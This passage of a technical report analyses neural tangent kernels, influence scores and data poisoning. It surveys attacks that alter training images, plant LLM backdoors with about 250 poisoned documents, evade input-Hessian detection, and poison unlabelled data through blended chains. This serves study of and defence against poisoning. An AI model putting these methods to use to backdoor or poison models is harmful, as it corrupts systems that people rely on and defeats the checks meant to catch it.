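The theorem covers G³ without the rescaling that follows attention in the experiments. Miñoza and colleagues argue that rescaling changes little if the data are incoherent, meaning no two training inputs have a similarity above b/√d. Here d is the number of input coordinates and b is a constant of moderate size. The condition number after rescaling is then κ³, with a relative error of order b².

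Image data are unlikely to meet this condition with a small b. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so b = 1 would mean that no similarity exceeds 0.036. Two handwritten 1s can easily have a similarity of 0.5, which requires b to be at least 14. The error term is then of order 196, which is too large for the estimate to be useful.

Incoherence also limits how much of the data can lie along one direction. Since μ₁² cannot exceed the sum of the squared entries of G, if b = 1, no direction could account for more than about 3.6% of the total squared length of the MNIST images. Elsewhere, Miñoza and colleagues rely on the opposite property to argue that attention improves accuracy. They describe natural images as having "high spectral concentration", meaning that a few directions account for most of the variation.

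Without incoherence, rescaling may or may not undo the cubing. As shown earlier, it does so completely for groups of duplicates when the groups have nothing in common. But in the three-example dataset, rescaling leaves the condition number at 729 because x₁ and x₂ have equal lengths after attention. Real images include both near-copies and partial overlaps, so the condition number would have to be measured after rescaling.

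### Distance from the kernel regime

In the first version of their paper, Miñoza and colleagues also tested convergence directly by training networks of different widths and measuring how far their predictions were from those of the infinite-width NTK.

| | 16 units | 1,024 units | 4,096 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain | 45.1 | 39.9 | 39.2 |
| MNIST, attention | 10.3 | 33.3 | 43.4 |
| CIFAR-10, plain | 246.2 | 101.7 | 56.9 |
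| CIFAR-10, attention | 3.7 | 10.4 | 12.6 |

The distance between a network and its NTK predictor falls with width for the plain network and rises for the attention network. But on CIFAR-10 the attention network is closer to its predictor at all three widths, and at 4,096 units its distance is less than a quarter of the plain network's. On MNIST, the plain network's distance falls by only 13% when the width m increases 256-fold, whereas it would fall by 94% if it shrank in proportion to 1/√m.

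A raw distance also depends on the size of the predictions, so the rise could partly reflect growing outputs. In the revision, a scale-invariant distance between kernels falls with width for attention too.

Part of the distance may also come from a difference in loss functions rather than from feature learning. In the first version, networks with more than two classes were trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, but the NTK predictor came from kernel ridge regression, which uses squared error. The two losses lead to different predictions even when the kernel never changes.

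A kernel can depend on the training data without any feature learning. In the attention network, attention uses the whole training set but has no trainable parameters, so its output stays the same throughout training. If the network were infinitely wide, its NTK would stay constant during training, but removing one image would still change it. So even if the attention network stays outside the kernel regime, this would not explain why its influence scores depend so much on the data.

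The experiments also don't establish how ordinary softmax attention would behave. When Miñoza and colleagues tried it in the revision, the attention step gave every image an output pointing in almost the same direction. This happened because inputs of length 1 have similarities between −1 and 1, which softmax attention divides by √d before exponentiating. For MNIST, the largest possible weight is then only about 7% greater than the smallest, so each image becomes roughly the average of the training set. The revision includes a proof about the condition number under a softmax-like map, but that proof exponentiates the eigenvalues of G, whereas softmax exponentiates each similarity separately and then normalises the rows.

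In a language model, attention works within a single text, so removing one text from the training data would affect how the model processes another only through the trained parameters.

### What the flip rates measure

The flip rates are the most direct evidence that attention increases sensitivity, but they vary considerably between settings. In the first version, with two classes, the rate on MNIST was 41.0% for the attention network and 8.4% for the plain one. For cars and planes from CIFAR-10, it was 14.0% with attention and 15.5% without. Miñoza and colleagues attribute the lack of a gap there to a lower condition number in the two-class data. They also report that the plain network was far more malleable than the attention network under a single-step attack on five classes of CIFAR-10.

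The size of the perturbation is also uncertain. The first version allows each input value to change by up to 0.3, and the revision by up to 0.03. But the flip rates for ten-class MNIST and CIFAR-10 under projected gradient descent are identical to one decimal place in both versions, so the revision probably corrects the description of the same experiment. Even 0.03 is a large change if the attack acts on images already scaled to length 1, because changing all 784 values by 0.03 moves an MNIST image by 0.84.

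As shown earlier, an influence changes sign when the prediction crosses the true label, which can happen after a very small change in the prediction. The attention network is more accurate than the plain one on all three datasets. If its predictions also lie closer to the labels, the same change in predictions would reverse the sign of more influences. Reporting how far the predictions moved would test this explanation.

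The theory offered to explain the gap compares two upper bounds. The bound on the coefficients α is proportional to the kernel's Lipschitz constant. Miñoza and colleagues derive an upper bound on this constant of order nμ₁ with attention and √n without it, so the ratio of the two is √n μ₁. Since the eigenvalues of G add up to n and at most 784 of them are non-zero, μ₁ is at least 77 on MNIST, and the ratio is at least 19,000. Miñoza and colleagues call the measured gap of 2 to 9 times consistent with it, but any smaller gap, or no gap at all, would be too. Neither bound determines how much the influence scores change, and both apply to attention without rescaling.

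The revision adds a lower bound on malleability. Its proof takes an upper limit on the change in each coefficient and assumes without proof that some perturbation always reaches that limit. The bound also falls with the square of the kernel's largest eigenvalue, so even if it were correct, it would guarantee less malleability for the cubed kernel than for the plain one.

The leave-one-out formula printed in both versions also contains a mistake, though it is probably harmless for this comparison. The formula divides by 1 + Aᵢᵢ, whereas exact removal divides by Aᵢᵢ. Dividing by 1 + Aᵢᵢ gives the effect of raising the ridge parameter for example i alone from λ to λ + 1, which reduces the example's weight without removing it. The result is the true effect multiplied by Aᵢᵢ/(1 + Aᵢᵢ). In these networks, an input of length 1 activates about half of the hidden units at the start of training, so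 its NTK value with itself is about 0.5. With λ = 0.001, Aᵢᵢ then lies between 2 and 1,000, and the formula gives at least two-thirds of the true effect. The error applies to both networks and is largest for isolated examples, but reducing an effect by a third seldom changes the sign of an influence.

### Malleability and accuracy

Adversarial training raised the plain network's flip rate on MNIST from 3.3% to 43.4% without any change in architecture, a much larger effect than adding attention had. Miñoza and colleagues conclude that malleability can come from either the architecture or the training procedure. Their result also makes the flip rate hard to use as a measure of vulnerability, because adversarial training is meant to make a network's predictions more robust to altered images.

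Their accuracy results do not show that attention is more vulnerable either. They removed the most influential 10% of training examples or replaced them with adversarial versions, then measured accuracy after further training. The table shows the results after 100 epochs, or passes through the training data.

| Dataset | Plain, examples removed | Attention, examples removed | Plain, examples replaced | Attention, examples replaced |
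|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8% | 99.3% | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.9% | 95.9% | 95.6% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.6% | 77.1% | 73.1% | 78.6% |

The attention network is more accurate in all 42 comparisons, and its lead is always exactly 1.5 percentage points on MNIST, 2.0 on Fashion-MNIST and 5.5 on CIFAR-10. These leads are the same after 1 and 10 epochs, and after adversarial training. The gap between separately trained networks would normally vary slightly, so these accuracies need an independent check before they can be used as evidence for either side.

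Neither version includes a poisoning attack. The closest experiments replace influential examples with adversarial versions, which are made to increase the loss on the altered images themselves. A poisoner would instead choose changes that alter the retrained model's predictions. Replacing the influential examples gave higher accuracy than removing them.

### How training changes the kernel

Most networks do not apply attention across their training set, and their kernels depend on the data only through training. Fort and colleagues found in 2020 that the NTK changes fastest at the start of training. In the networks they trained, the kernel outperformed the initial one by a factor of three within three or four epochs. Loo and colleagues reported in 2022 that adversarial training quickly produces a different NTK from ordinary training. This kernel made predictions more robust to altered test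 images even when ordinary training followed.

In a more recent study, *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*, Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta (2026) measure how much of what a network learns ends up in its kernel. They trained a network to predict the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting, given only the proportions of its chemical elements. They then ran kernel ridge regression twice, once with the network's NTK from before training and once with its NTK from after training.

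| Predictor | Mean error (kelvin) | Root-mean-square error (kelvin) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 2.11 | 7.20 |
| Regression with the trained NTK | 2.24 | 7.61 |
| Regression with the initial NTK | 21.7 | 31.9 |

The trained kernel predicts almost as well as the network. The initial kernel does worse than predicting zero for every material, since the average transition temperature is 17.5 kelvin. Some of the initial kernel's error may therefore come from a poor choice of scale or ridge parameter, and the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of training.

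Kaplan and colleagues also found that a few directions dominate the trained kernel. For 10,000 materials, fewer than ten eigenvalues were between a million and a billion. If the ridge parameter suppressed all the other directions, the leverages of the 10,000 examples would add up to less than ten, averaging below 0.001. On this measure, training makes the fit in each direction depend on many examples.

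Training can also connect examples that were unrelated before. The compounds CeCoIn₅ and YbRh₂Si₂ share no elements, so the inner product of their compositions is zero. But both are heavy-fermion materials, in which electrons behave as if they were unusually heavy, and the trained NTK places them close together even though the network never received this classification as a label. With such a kernel, an incorrect temperature for one compound can affect the prediction for the other, which could not happen directly under plain inner products.

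### Low leverage under a learned kernel

Low leverage under a trained kernel doesn't guarantee that a network depends little on each label, because the labels also helped determine the kernel. Deep kernel learning, for example, chooses its network by maximising the log-probability given earlier, −½yᵀAy − ½ ln det(K + λI), in which the first term rewards a good fit and the second penalises complexity.

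Suppose training can also multiply K and λ by a common factor s. This leaves the predictions unchanged but divides the first term by s and adds −(n/2) ln s to the second. The best choice is s = yᵀAy/n, which makes the first term −n/2 for any kernel. Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk pointed out in 2021 that any further improvement must then come from reducing the determinant, which is smaller when the inputs are more strongly correlated. They found that the resulting overfitting can be worse than that of an ordinary network trained without the probabilistic treatment.

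In a small example, four training inputs have the labels +1, +1, −1 and −1, and λ = 0.1 before rescaling. Under the kernel K = I, any two different inputs have similarity zero. A sufficiently flexible network could instead produce K = yyᵀ, the matrix towards which labels pull the kernel, and so raise the log-probability by 5.6. If we flip the second label, the network can produce the new yyᵀ and raise the log-probability by the same amount, so the objective reaches the same value with the false label as with the correct one.

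The next table compares the predictions at the first two inputs after this flip. Before the flip, both predictions are 0.98 under the learned kernel and 0.91 under K = I.

| Kernel | First input after the flip | Second input after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated inputs, K = I | 0.91 | −0.91 |
| Learned kernel, frozen | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Learned kernel, learned again | 0.98 | −0.98 |

Each example has a leverage of only 0.24 under the frozen learned kernel, so the flip appears to move the prediction at the second input by 0.49. When the network relearns the kernel, the prediction moves by 1.95, four times as far. At the first input, the frozen kernel overestimates the change, giving a drop of 0.49 when the prediction actually returns to its original value.

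Measurements with a frozen NTK can therefore underestimate how easily a network memorises a false label and overestimate how far the error spreads to other inputs. This limitation applies to the flip rates above and to any leverage calculated from a trained kernel like that of Kaplan and colleagues. Its severity depends on how freely training can reshape the kernel. The example assumes complete freedom, which smaller networks or shorter training would not allow.

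### Influence during training

An example's influence also depends on when during training we measure it. An example can first help a prediction and later harm it, and its influence can peak sharply when a network begins to learn a new distinction. In language models, the influence of individual tokens (words or parts of words) also shifts as the model moves between stages of learning.

A changing kernel can cause these reversals, but it isn't necessary. Consider gradient descent with very small steps and a fixed kernel of plain inner products, starting from a prediction of zero. By time t, the model has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−μⱼt) of the pattern along direction j. The weight of example i's label at a new input x is therefore

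wᵢ(t) = Σⱼ sᵢⱼtⱼ(1 − exp(−μⱼt))/μⱼ

where sᵢⱼ and tⱼ are again the coordinates of xᵢ and x along direction j. In the three-example dataset, take the new input x = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which lies on the far side of x₂ from x₁. Its similarity to x₁ is 0.6. The next table shows the weight of x₁'s label at x.

| Time t | Strong direction | Weak direction | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.26 | −0.09 | 0.17 |
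| 1 | 0.36 | −0.16 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.42 | −0.30 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.43 | −0.57 | −0.14 |
| 20 | 0.43 | −0.88 | −0.45 |

The model first learns what x₁ and x₂ have in common, so a higher label for x₁ raises the prediction at x. Later it learns how they differ. Because x differs from x₁ in the same way as x₂ does, but by more, a higher label for x₁ now lowers the prediction at x. The influence changes sign although the kernel stays the same, so a sign change during training is not evidence of feature learning on its own.

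Comparing two networks at the same epoch can be misleading. If one learns weak directions faster, it may already have reversed the influence of a training example that the other will reverse later. The difference would then reflect training speed and might disappear once both had converged.

### When adaptation lowers sensitivity

An extension of the two-parameter network from the previous section shows when adapting a kernel reduces sensitivity and when it increases it. Let f(x) = Σⱼuⱼvⱼxⱼ, with two parameters for each input coordinate, and let training minimise the squared error plus λΣⱼ(uⱼ² + vⱼ²). For a given slope uⱼvⱼ, the smallest possible value of uⱼ² + vⱼ² is 2|uⱼvⱼ|, so the penalty on each slope is proportional to its absolute value. The trained NTK gives each coordinate a weight of uⱼ² + vⱼ², which is zero for coordinates the network has not learned to use.

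Suppose c training inputs are identical, have length 1 and are the only ones to use their coordinate. Let ȳ be their average label. The adaptive network shrinks ȳ towards zero by λ/c, and predicts zero if |ȳ| is less than λ/c. Ridge regression with a fixed linear kernel predicts cȳ/(c + λ). With λ = 1, their predictions are as follows.

| Change | Fixed kernel | Adaptive network |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated example, label flipped from 1 to −1 | 0.50 to −0.50 | 0 to 0 |
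| Isolated example, label raised from 1 to 3 | 0.50 to 1.50 | 0 to 2 |
| Ten copies labelled 1, one label flipped to −1 | 0.91 to 0.73 | 0.90 to 0.70 |

The adaptive network does not fit an ordinary label on an isolated example, because learning the example's coordinate would reduce the error too little. If the label is extreme, the network learns the coordinate, and its prediction changes twice as much as the fixed kernel's. Among the ten copies, one false label affects the adaptive network slightly more than the fixed kernel.

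The ridge parameter λ determines how much protection adaptation offers. With λ = 0.1, the network learns the isolated coordinate even from an ordinary label. Flipping that label from 1 to −1 moves the network's prediction by 1.80, almost as much as the 1.82 under the fixed kernel.

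## When does strong influence become vulnerability to poisoning?

Influence scores measure the effects of examples already in the training set. An attacker can add new examples or alter existing ones, so vulnerability to poisoning depends on worst-case influence, the largest effect the attacker could achieve with a single example. The influence scores of existing examples don't determine worst-case influence, or vice versa.

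### Existing and worst-case influence

With a fixed kernel, we can calculate the effect of an example that is not in the training set yet. Adding an example at position z with label y_z changes the prediction at x by

c(x, z)/(v(z) + λ) · (y_z − f(z)),  where c(x, z) = k(x, z) − k(x)ᵀAk(z)

Here f is the model before the addition, c(x, z) is the part of the similarity between x and z that the existing training inputs do not account for, and v(z) = c(z, z). This is the leave-one-out formula applied in reverse, with the new example's label weight as the fraction.

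The next table applies the formula to the earlier example of duplicates, with λ = 0.1 and correct labels of +1. In each row, the test input is at the same position as the examples, and no other training input resembles it.

| Examples at this position | Prediction | Change after removing one | Change after adding one labelled −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct example | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ten correct copies | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.18 |
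| None | 0 | No example to remove | 0.91 |

An isolated training example can strongly influence a model without harming it. For example, the training set might contain only one photograph of a rare bird, correctly labelled, without which the model could not learn to recognise that bird. The photograph's strong influence does show that the training data are sparse around it, which an attacker could exploit by adding another photograph. But the attacker cannot do this if all photographs of rare birds come from a trusted source.

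In the last row, no existing example influences the prediction, yet adding one example changes it by 0.91. A search for highly influential examples would not reveal this weakness.

Poisoned examples can also have low influence, since the middle row's figure of 0.001 would be the same if all ten copies were poisoned.

In the table, the new example is at the test input, which is not always the most damaging position. Wherever the example is placed, its label's weight is at most √v(x)/(2√λ). This limit is 1.58 where there are no training examples and 0.16 where there are ten copies. It depends on how well the training inputs cover x, not on whether their labels are correct.

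### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

An attacker looks for the data that will do the most damage after training, and training is itself a search for the best model. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, write an untargeted attack as one optimisation problem inside another:

- Outer problem: choose the poisoned examples P that maximise the error rate of the model h on clean data.
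- Inner problem: h is the model that minimises the training loss on the clean examples S and the poisoned examples P together.
- Limits: every example in P must belong to a permitted set 𝒞, and P may contain at most ε times as many examples as S.

The set 𝒞 might contain only images with valid pixel values. In a targeted attack, the outer problem is to maximise the loss on one chosen input. If the attacker can supply only one example and wants to move one prediction, the solution to the outer problem is the worst-case influence.

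The problem is difficult because every candidate for P requires another training run. The influence function replaces these runs with a linear approximation. Suppose the attacker moves one training input by a small δ and leaves its label unchanged. The gradient of the loss on that example changes by about Mδ, where M contains the derivatives of the gradient with respect to the input. By the same reasoning as for a change of weight, the trained parameters move by about −H⁻¹Mδ/n, and the loss on the test input changes by

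gᵀδ,  where g = −MᵀH⁻¹∇L(test)/n

The inner problem is gone, and the outer problem is now to maximise a linear function of δ. If the length of δ can be at most r, the best solution is to move the input a distance r in the direction of g, which raises the loss by r‖g‖. To first order, the length of g therefore measures how much a small change to this example can raise the loss.

Repeating the calculation for the prediction instead of the loss shows how much this differs from the effect of removing an example. The table uses the three-example dataset with plain inner products, λ = 0.2 and x = (0.6, 0, 0.8).

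| Example | Effect of the example on f(x) | Largest first-order effect of moving it by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| x₂ | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| x₃ | 2.00 | 0.16 |

Removing x₂ changes the prediction only a fiftieth as much as removing x₃, but a small move of x₂ can change it more than a quarter as much as a small move of x₃. Refitting after the most damaging move of x₂ lowers the prediction by 0.05, a larger change than deleting x₂ causes.

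The label of x₂ currently has little effect because it nearly matches the prediction from the other examples. But the fitted function is steep, with a slope of 2.98 in its steepest direction. Moving x₂ by 0.1 in that direction changes the predicted value there by 0.30, so the unchanged label no longer matches it. With a label weight of 0.12, this mismatch changes the prediction at x by about 0.036. The rest of the change comes from the existing training error on x₂, which is small.

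### Attacks that alter training images

In 2017, Koh and Liang tested the first-order method on Inception v3, an image network trained on ImageNet. They retrained only its top layer, using 1,800 images, to distinguish dogs from fish. The original model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of those 591, they searched for changes to the training images that would make the retrained model misclassify that test image. The changed images had to keep the same 8-bit pixel values, so they looked identical to the originals.

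| Training images altered | Test images misclassified after retraining |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 10 | 590 of 591 |

Each test image was attacked separately, with its own altered training set, so these figures do not mean that one altered image made the classifier fail in general. In another test, Koh and Liang aimed a single alteration at 30 photographs of the same dog and changed the predictions for 16 of them.

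Because the lower layers were frozen, the kernel stayed fixed in this experiment, and the attack worked entirely through the direct effect. The attack moved the training images by less than 1% of the average distance between an image and the centre of its class when measured in pixel space, but by about the full average distance when measured in the network's feature space. Koh and Liang point out that a defender might therefore detect the attack by examining features.

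Koh and Liang also observed that the attack moved a training example in a direction in which the data vary little, causing the model to overfit along that direction. The formula for label weights shows the same sensitivity to weak directions. Altering ambiguous or mislabelled images was especially effective because the model already had a high loss on them. They expected such attacks to become harder as the training set grows.

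### Infusion

*Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tests the same idea by training whole networks. It trains a small residual network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images for ten epochs. For each attack, it picks a test image and a target class, alters 100 of the training images (0.2%), and repeats the last epoch with the altered images. It runs 2,000 attacks, one for each combination of 200 test images and ten classes.

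Every attack raised the probability of the target class, by 23 percentage points on average, but most did not make the target the model's top prediction. The target was the top prediction in 10% of cases before the attack and 37% after. The 10% follows from the design, because one of the ten targets for each image is the class the model already predicts. In the other 1,800 cases, the attack had to change the prediction, and it did so in 547 (30%).

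Two comparisons show that the influence function contributed to the result. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, and altering the training images with the most negative influence on the target worked much better than altering randomly chosen ones. An image's existing influence can therefore help an attacker decide what to alter, even though it does not measure how much damage an alteration can do. Replacing the same 100 images with copies of the test image, labelled with the target class, was a cruder attack but raised the probability more.

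The attack generally weakened when Rosser and colleagues retrained for more epochs, up to a full run from scratch, which is closer to ordinary training. They suggest that longer training lets the network recover and higher-order effects accumulate. The network's NTK also has more time to change during a longer run, but they did not measure how much this contributed to the decline. Images altered for one architecture had only a weak and inconsistent effect on another.

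The results for language models were weaker. Rosser and colleagues trained a model with 8 million parameters on short stories and tried to make it prefer one animal's name where another belonged. They altered 100 of the 64,000 documents used in the last 1,000 training steps. The chosen animal's probability rose more than those of other animals, but it exceeded the correct animal's probability at only about 0.1% of the positions tested. In a separate experiment with simple ciphers, the attack could do little to change predictions the model was already confident in.

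Rosser and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to errors in the influence estimates and to the difficulty of optimising text, which cannot change by tiny amounts because it consists of separate tokens. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of changing the data. A failed attack of this kind may therefore result from a poor estimate rather than a robust model. Any one attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case influence.

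### Which datasets are easy to poison?

Suya and colleagues looked for properties of the data that explain why the same attacks succeed on some datasets and fail on others. They ran four leading attacks on linear classifiers, adding poisoned examples equal to 3% of the training set. Their explanation uses three distances, all measured along the direction in which the clean classifier's output increases:

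- Separation is the distance between the averages of the two classes.
- Spread is the standard deviation within the classes.
- Range is the distance between the two most extreme positions at which the attacker may place an example.

The next table shows the results of the most damaging attack on a linear support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary to leave a margin between the classes. The MNIST rows are pairs of digits, Adult contains census records, Dogfish contains the images from Koh and Liang's experiment, and Enron contains legitimate email and spam. Filtered Enron leaves out the 3% of emails closest to the boundary.

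| Dataset | Error before attack (%) | Increase (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 and 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6 and 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4 and 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

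Datasets with high ratios were hard to poison. Accuracy before the attack was a poor guide, since Filtered Enron had the lowest error and suffered the largest increase. (For the ratios, Suya and colleagues used only test examples that the clean model classified correctly. With all test examples included, the ratios for Adult no longer matched its small increase.)

Separation and spread describe the existing data, while range describes what an attacker could add. Both appear in an upper bound that Suya and colleagues prove for the error rate after the best possible attack:

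error rate ≤ L(clean model) + ε·ℓ(range)

Here L is the clean model's average loss on clean data, and ℓ(range) is the highest loss it could have on a permitted example. The bound holds because the poisoned model minimises the combined loss on clean and poisoned data, so its combined loss cannot exceed the clean model's. With a common loss such as hinge loss, which is 1 at the boundary and grows linearly on the wrong side, the combined loss is also at least as large as the error rate. Suppose the clean loss is 0.05 and ε = 0.03. With a range of 4, the highest hinge loss is 5 and the error rate cannot exceed 0.20. With a range of 30, the limit is 0.98, which is almost no guarantee.

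On Dogfish, vulnerability also depends heavily on the attacker's aim. Poison equal to 3% of the training set raised the overall error by 7.9 points, whereas Koh and Liang could change most of the predictions they targeted, one at a time, by altering a single training image out of 1,800. The studies used different classifiers and allowed different changes, but the main difference is that a targeted attack needs to move the boundary at only one point.

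Suya and colleagues also tested whether better features make a linear classifier harder to poison. They took features of CIFAR-10 truck and ship images from networks at different stages of training and fitted a linear classifier to each set. The poison affected only this last layer, not the features. As the features improved, both ratios rose and the attacks did less damage. The correlation between each ratio and the increase in error was −0.98. A kernel learned from data can therefore reduce vulnerability, at least when the attacker cannot alter the data used to learn it.

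Suya and colleagues acknowledge two limits to this evidence. The ratios correlate with vulnerability across a small number of datasets, which does not prove that they cause it. The exact worst case is known only for an idealised one-dimensional problem, so a dataset that resists all four attacks might still be vulnerable to a stronger one.

### Many copies of one poisoned example

An attacker who can add many examples does not need any of them to be very influential. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, calculates the combined effect of m nearly identical poisoned points under kernel ridge regression. Let k₀ be their similarity to the target input, k₁ their similarity to each other, and y their label. The prediction at the target shifts by

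k₀ym/(λ + k₁m)

(Granziol writes the ridge term as nλ, while this report writes the whole term as λ.) As with the duplicates, the poisoned points share the fit equally, so each receives the coefficient y/(λ + k₁m). The shift is k₀ times the sum of the m coefficients.

The next table uses k₀ = 0.95, k₁ = y = 1 and λ = 5. The last column adds up the influence-function estimates for the individual points, as an analyst might to estimate the whole group's effect.

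| Poisoned points m | Shift in the prediction | Change after removing one | Sum of influence estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 0.86 | 0.002 | 0.08 |

The shift grows almost in proportion to m at first, reaches half its maximum when m = λ/k₁, and levels off at k₀y/k₁, which is 0.95 here. Each point's influence falls as m grows. The summed estimate equals the true shift times λ/(λ + k₁m). For fifty points, it is only 9% of the true shift and is lower than the estimate for a single point.

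This example agrees with two findings about influence estimates. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins) reports that the estimates tend to understate the effect of removing examples when a model has many parameters relative to its training data. *Delta-Influence*, which proposes a method for tracing poisoned data, reports that leading influence methods often fail to identify the poisoned examples that cause a model's abnormal behaviour.

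Granziol's formula assumes that the poisoned points form a tight cluster and that they dominate the change at the target, so that interactions with the clean data are negligible. If clean examples lie close to the target, they resist the poison. For exact copies, the formula for a single added example extends to this case:

shift = c(x, z) · m(y − f(z))/(λ + m·v(z))

Suppose there are ten clean copies labelled +1 at the target, and the attacker adds copies labelled −1 at the same position, again with λ = 5.

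| Poisoned points | Shift with no clean copies | Shift with ten clean copies | Prediction with ten clean copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.17 | −0.10 | 0.56 |
| 5 | −0.50 | −0.42 | 0.25 |
| 50 | −0.91 | −1.28 | −0.62 |

The clean copies reduce the effect of a few poisoned points. With fifty poisoned points, the prediction shifts more than it would without clean data, but only because it starts at 0.67 instead of zero. The prediction stays positive until the poisoned copies outnumber the clean ones.

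A backdoor can avoid this competition because clean training examples do not contain the trigger. In Granziol's experiment on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned, adding the trigger to images from the nine other classes reduced the average distance of their features from the centre of the target class to between 0.2 and 0.3 of its usual value. This supports the assumption of a cluster, but Granziol does not quantify how the remaining spread affects the formula. The network had also learned its features from the poisoned data, whereas the formula takes the kernel as given.

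In this formula, the number of poisoned points an attacker needs also depends on how λ scales with the size of the training set. If λ stays fixed as the training set grows, and clean data near the target remain negligible, the same number of points produces the same shift. If λ grows in proportion to the number of examples, as the usual stability bounds assume, the attacker needs a constant fraction of the training set.

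### Why input curvature can miss the poison

A defender might try to detect a backdoor by looking for directions in which a small change to an input affects the loss unusually strongly. The input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, describes these directions. For the loss ½(f(x) − y)² it is

∇f∇fᵀ + (f(x) − y)∇²f

Granziol analyses the part ∇f∇fᵀ, whose only non-zero eigenvalue is the squared slope of f. Under the kernel exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)), where r is the distance between two inputs, the poisoned cluster adds a smooth bump to f. At a distance r from the bump's centre, this eigenvalue is r²/ℓ⁴ times the square of the shift in f at that point.

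The effect of the poison can therefore become large before the eigenvalue stands out. When the shift in the example above falls from 0.48 to 0.16, the eigenvalue falls to a ninth of its value, so a moderate shift can produce an eigenvalue smaller than those clean data produce. The slope is also close to zero near the top of the bump, where the shift is greatest. A plain inner-product kernel has no such flat top, and Granziol finds no built-in delay for it.

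Granziol concludes that such spectral methods provably cannot detect poison close to the target, but the proof covers only the slope term. The other term does not vanish near the top of the bump, so the total curvature need not be small. With fifty poisoned points, ℓ = 1 and the loss measured against the attacker's label, the slope term is about 0.08 and the other term is about 0.12 in most directions. The other term does not reveal the trigger, however, because it is nearly the same in every direction.

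The delay also appeared in experiments with a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. As Granziol increased the fraction of poisoned images, the attack began to succeed before the leading eigenvector of the input Hessian clearly matched the trigger.

### How many poisoned documents does a language model need?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents, rather than their share of the training data, determined whether a backdoor worked. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text, and planted a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. With 250 poisoned documents the backdoor worked at every size, although these made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for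 the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. With 100 documents it did not work. In a related experiment with a backdoor that switched the model's language, further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect. In later work, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) develops a theory in which the effect of poison scales differently in different regimes, with experiments on four model sizes. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) varies the number of poisoned documents for models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with one training run per setting. Granziol's formula would predict a near-constant number if λ and the similarities stayed the same as models and datasets grew, but Souly and colleagues did not measure any kernel, so their result does not test that explanation. Another possible explanation, which they raise themselves, is that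 larger models learn more from each example.

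## Can poisoning work by changing the kernel itself?

Poisoning can work by changing the kernel, and attacks that use unlabelled data give the clearest evidence. Kernel ridge regression predicts with a weighted sum of training labels, so an example without a label has no direct effect on predictions. If adding one changes a prediction, either the similarities between other inputs have changed or the training method has generated a label for the new example. Attacks on prompts and on trained networks can also succeed with very few examples, but a fixed kernel explains much of their success.

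### Bridges of unlabelled examples

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Graph-based methods link similar inputs and favour predictions that differ little between linked inputs, as the graph kernel described earlier does. Suppose a target lies at 0 on a line, between an example labelled +1 at −1.5 and one labelled −1 at 3. Each link between neighbours has strength exp(−d²), where d is the distance between them. The method keeps the two labels fixed and gives the target the value that minimises the sum of squared differences along the links, weighted by their strength. This value is the average of the two labels with the same weights, which is 0.998 because the link to the nearer example is much stronger.

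An attacker now places unlabelled points at equal intervals between the target and the example labelled −1. A chain of n equal links is 1/n as strong as one of its links, but each short link is far more than n times as strong as the single long link the chain replaces, so the chain is much stronger than that link.

| Unlabelled points added | Strength of connection to the −1 example | Value at the target |
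|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.123 | −0.08 |
| 5 | 0.130 | −0.10 |

Two unlabelled points are enough to change the predicted class. The labels and the other inputs stay the same, so the change comes entirely from the kernel.

Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, uses similar chains against image classifiers, but they work by a different route. The classifiers guess labels for the unlabelled images during training and then train on their own guesses. The attack has three steps:

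1. The attacker chooses a target image and a labelled training image from the class that the target should be mistaken for.
2. The attacker adds unlabelled images that blend gradually from the labelled image into the target.
3. The network labels the first blend correctly, because it is almost identical to the labelled image. Training on that guess makes the network confident about the next blend, and the label spreads along the chain until it reaches the target.

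Carlini tested the attack on three datasets and seven training methods. In many settings it succeeded with blends equal to 0.1% of the unlabelled data, while comparable clean-label attacks on supervised training had to alter 1% of the labelled data. The more accurate training methods were easier to attack. Their accuracy comes from spreading labels from known examples to similar ones, and the attack relies on the same process.

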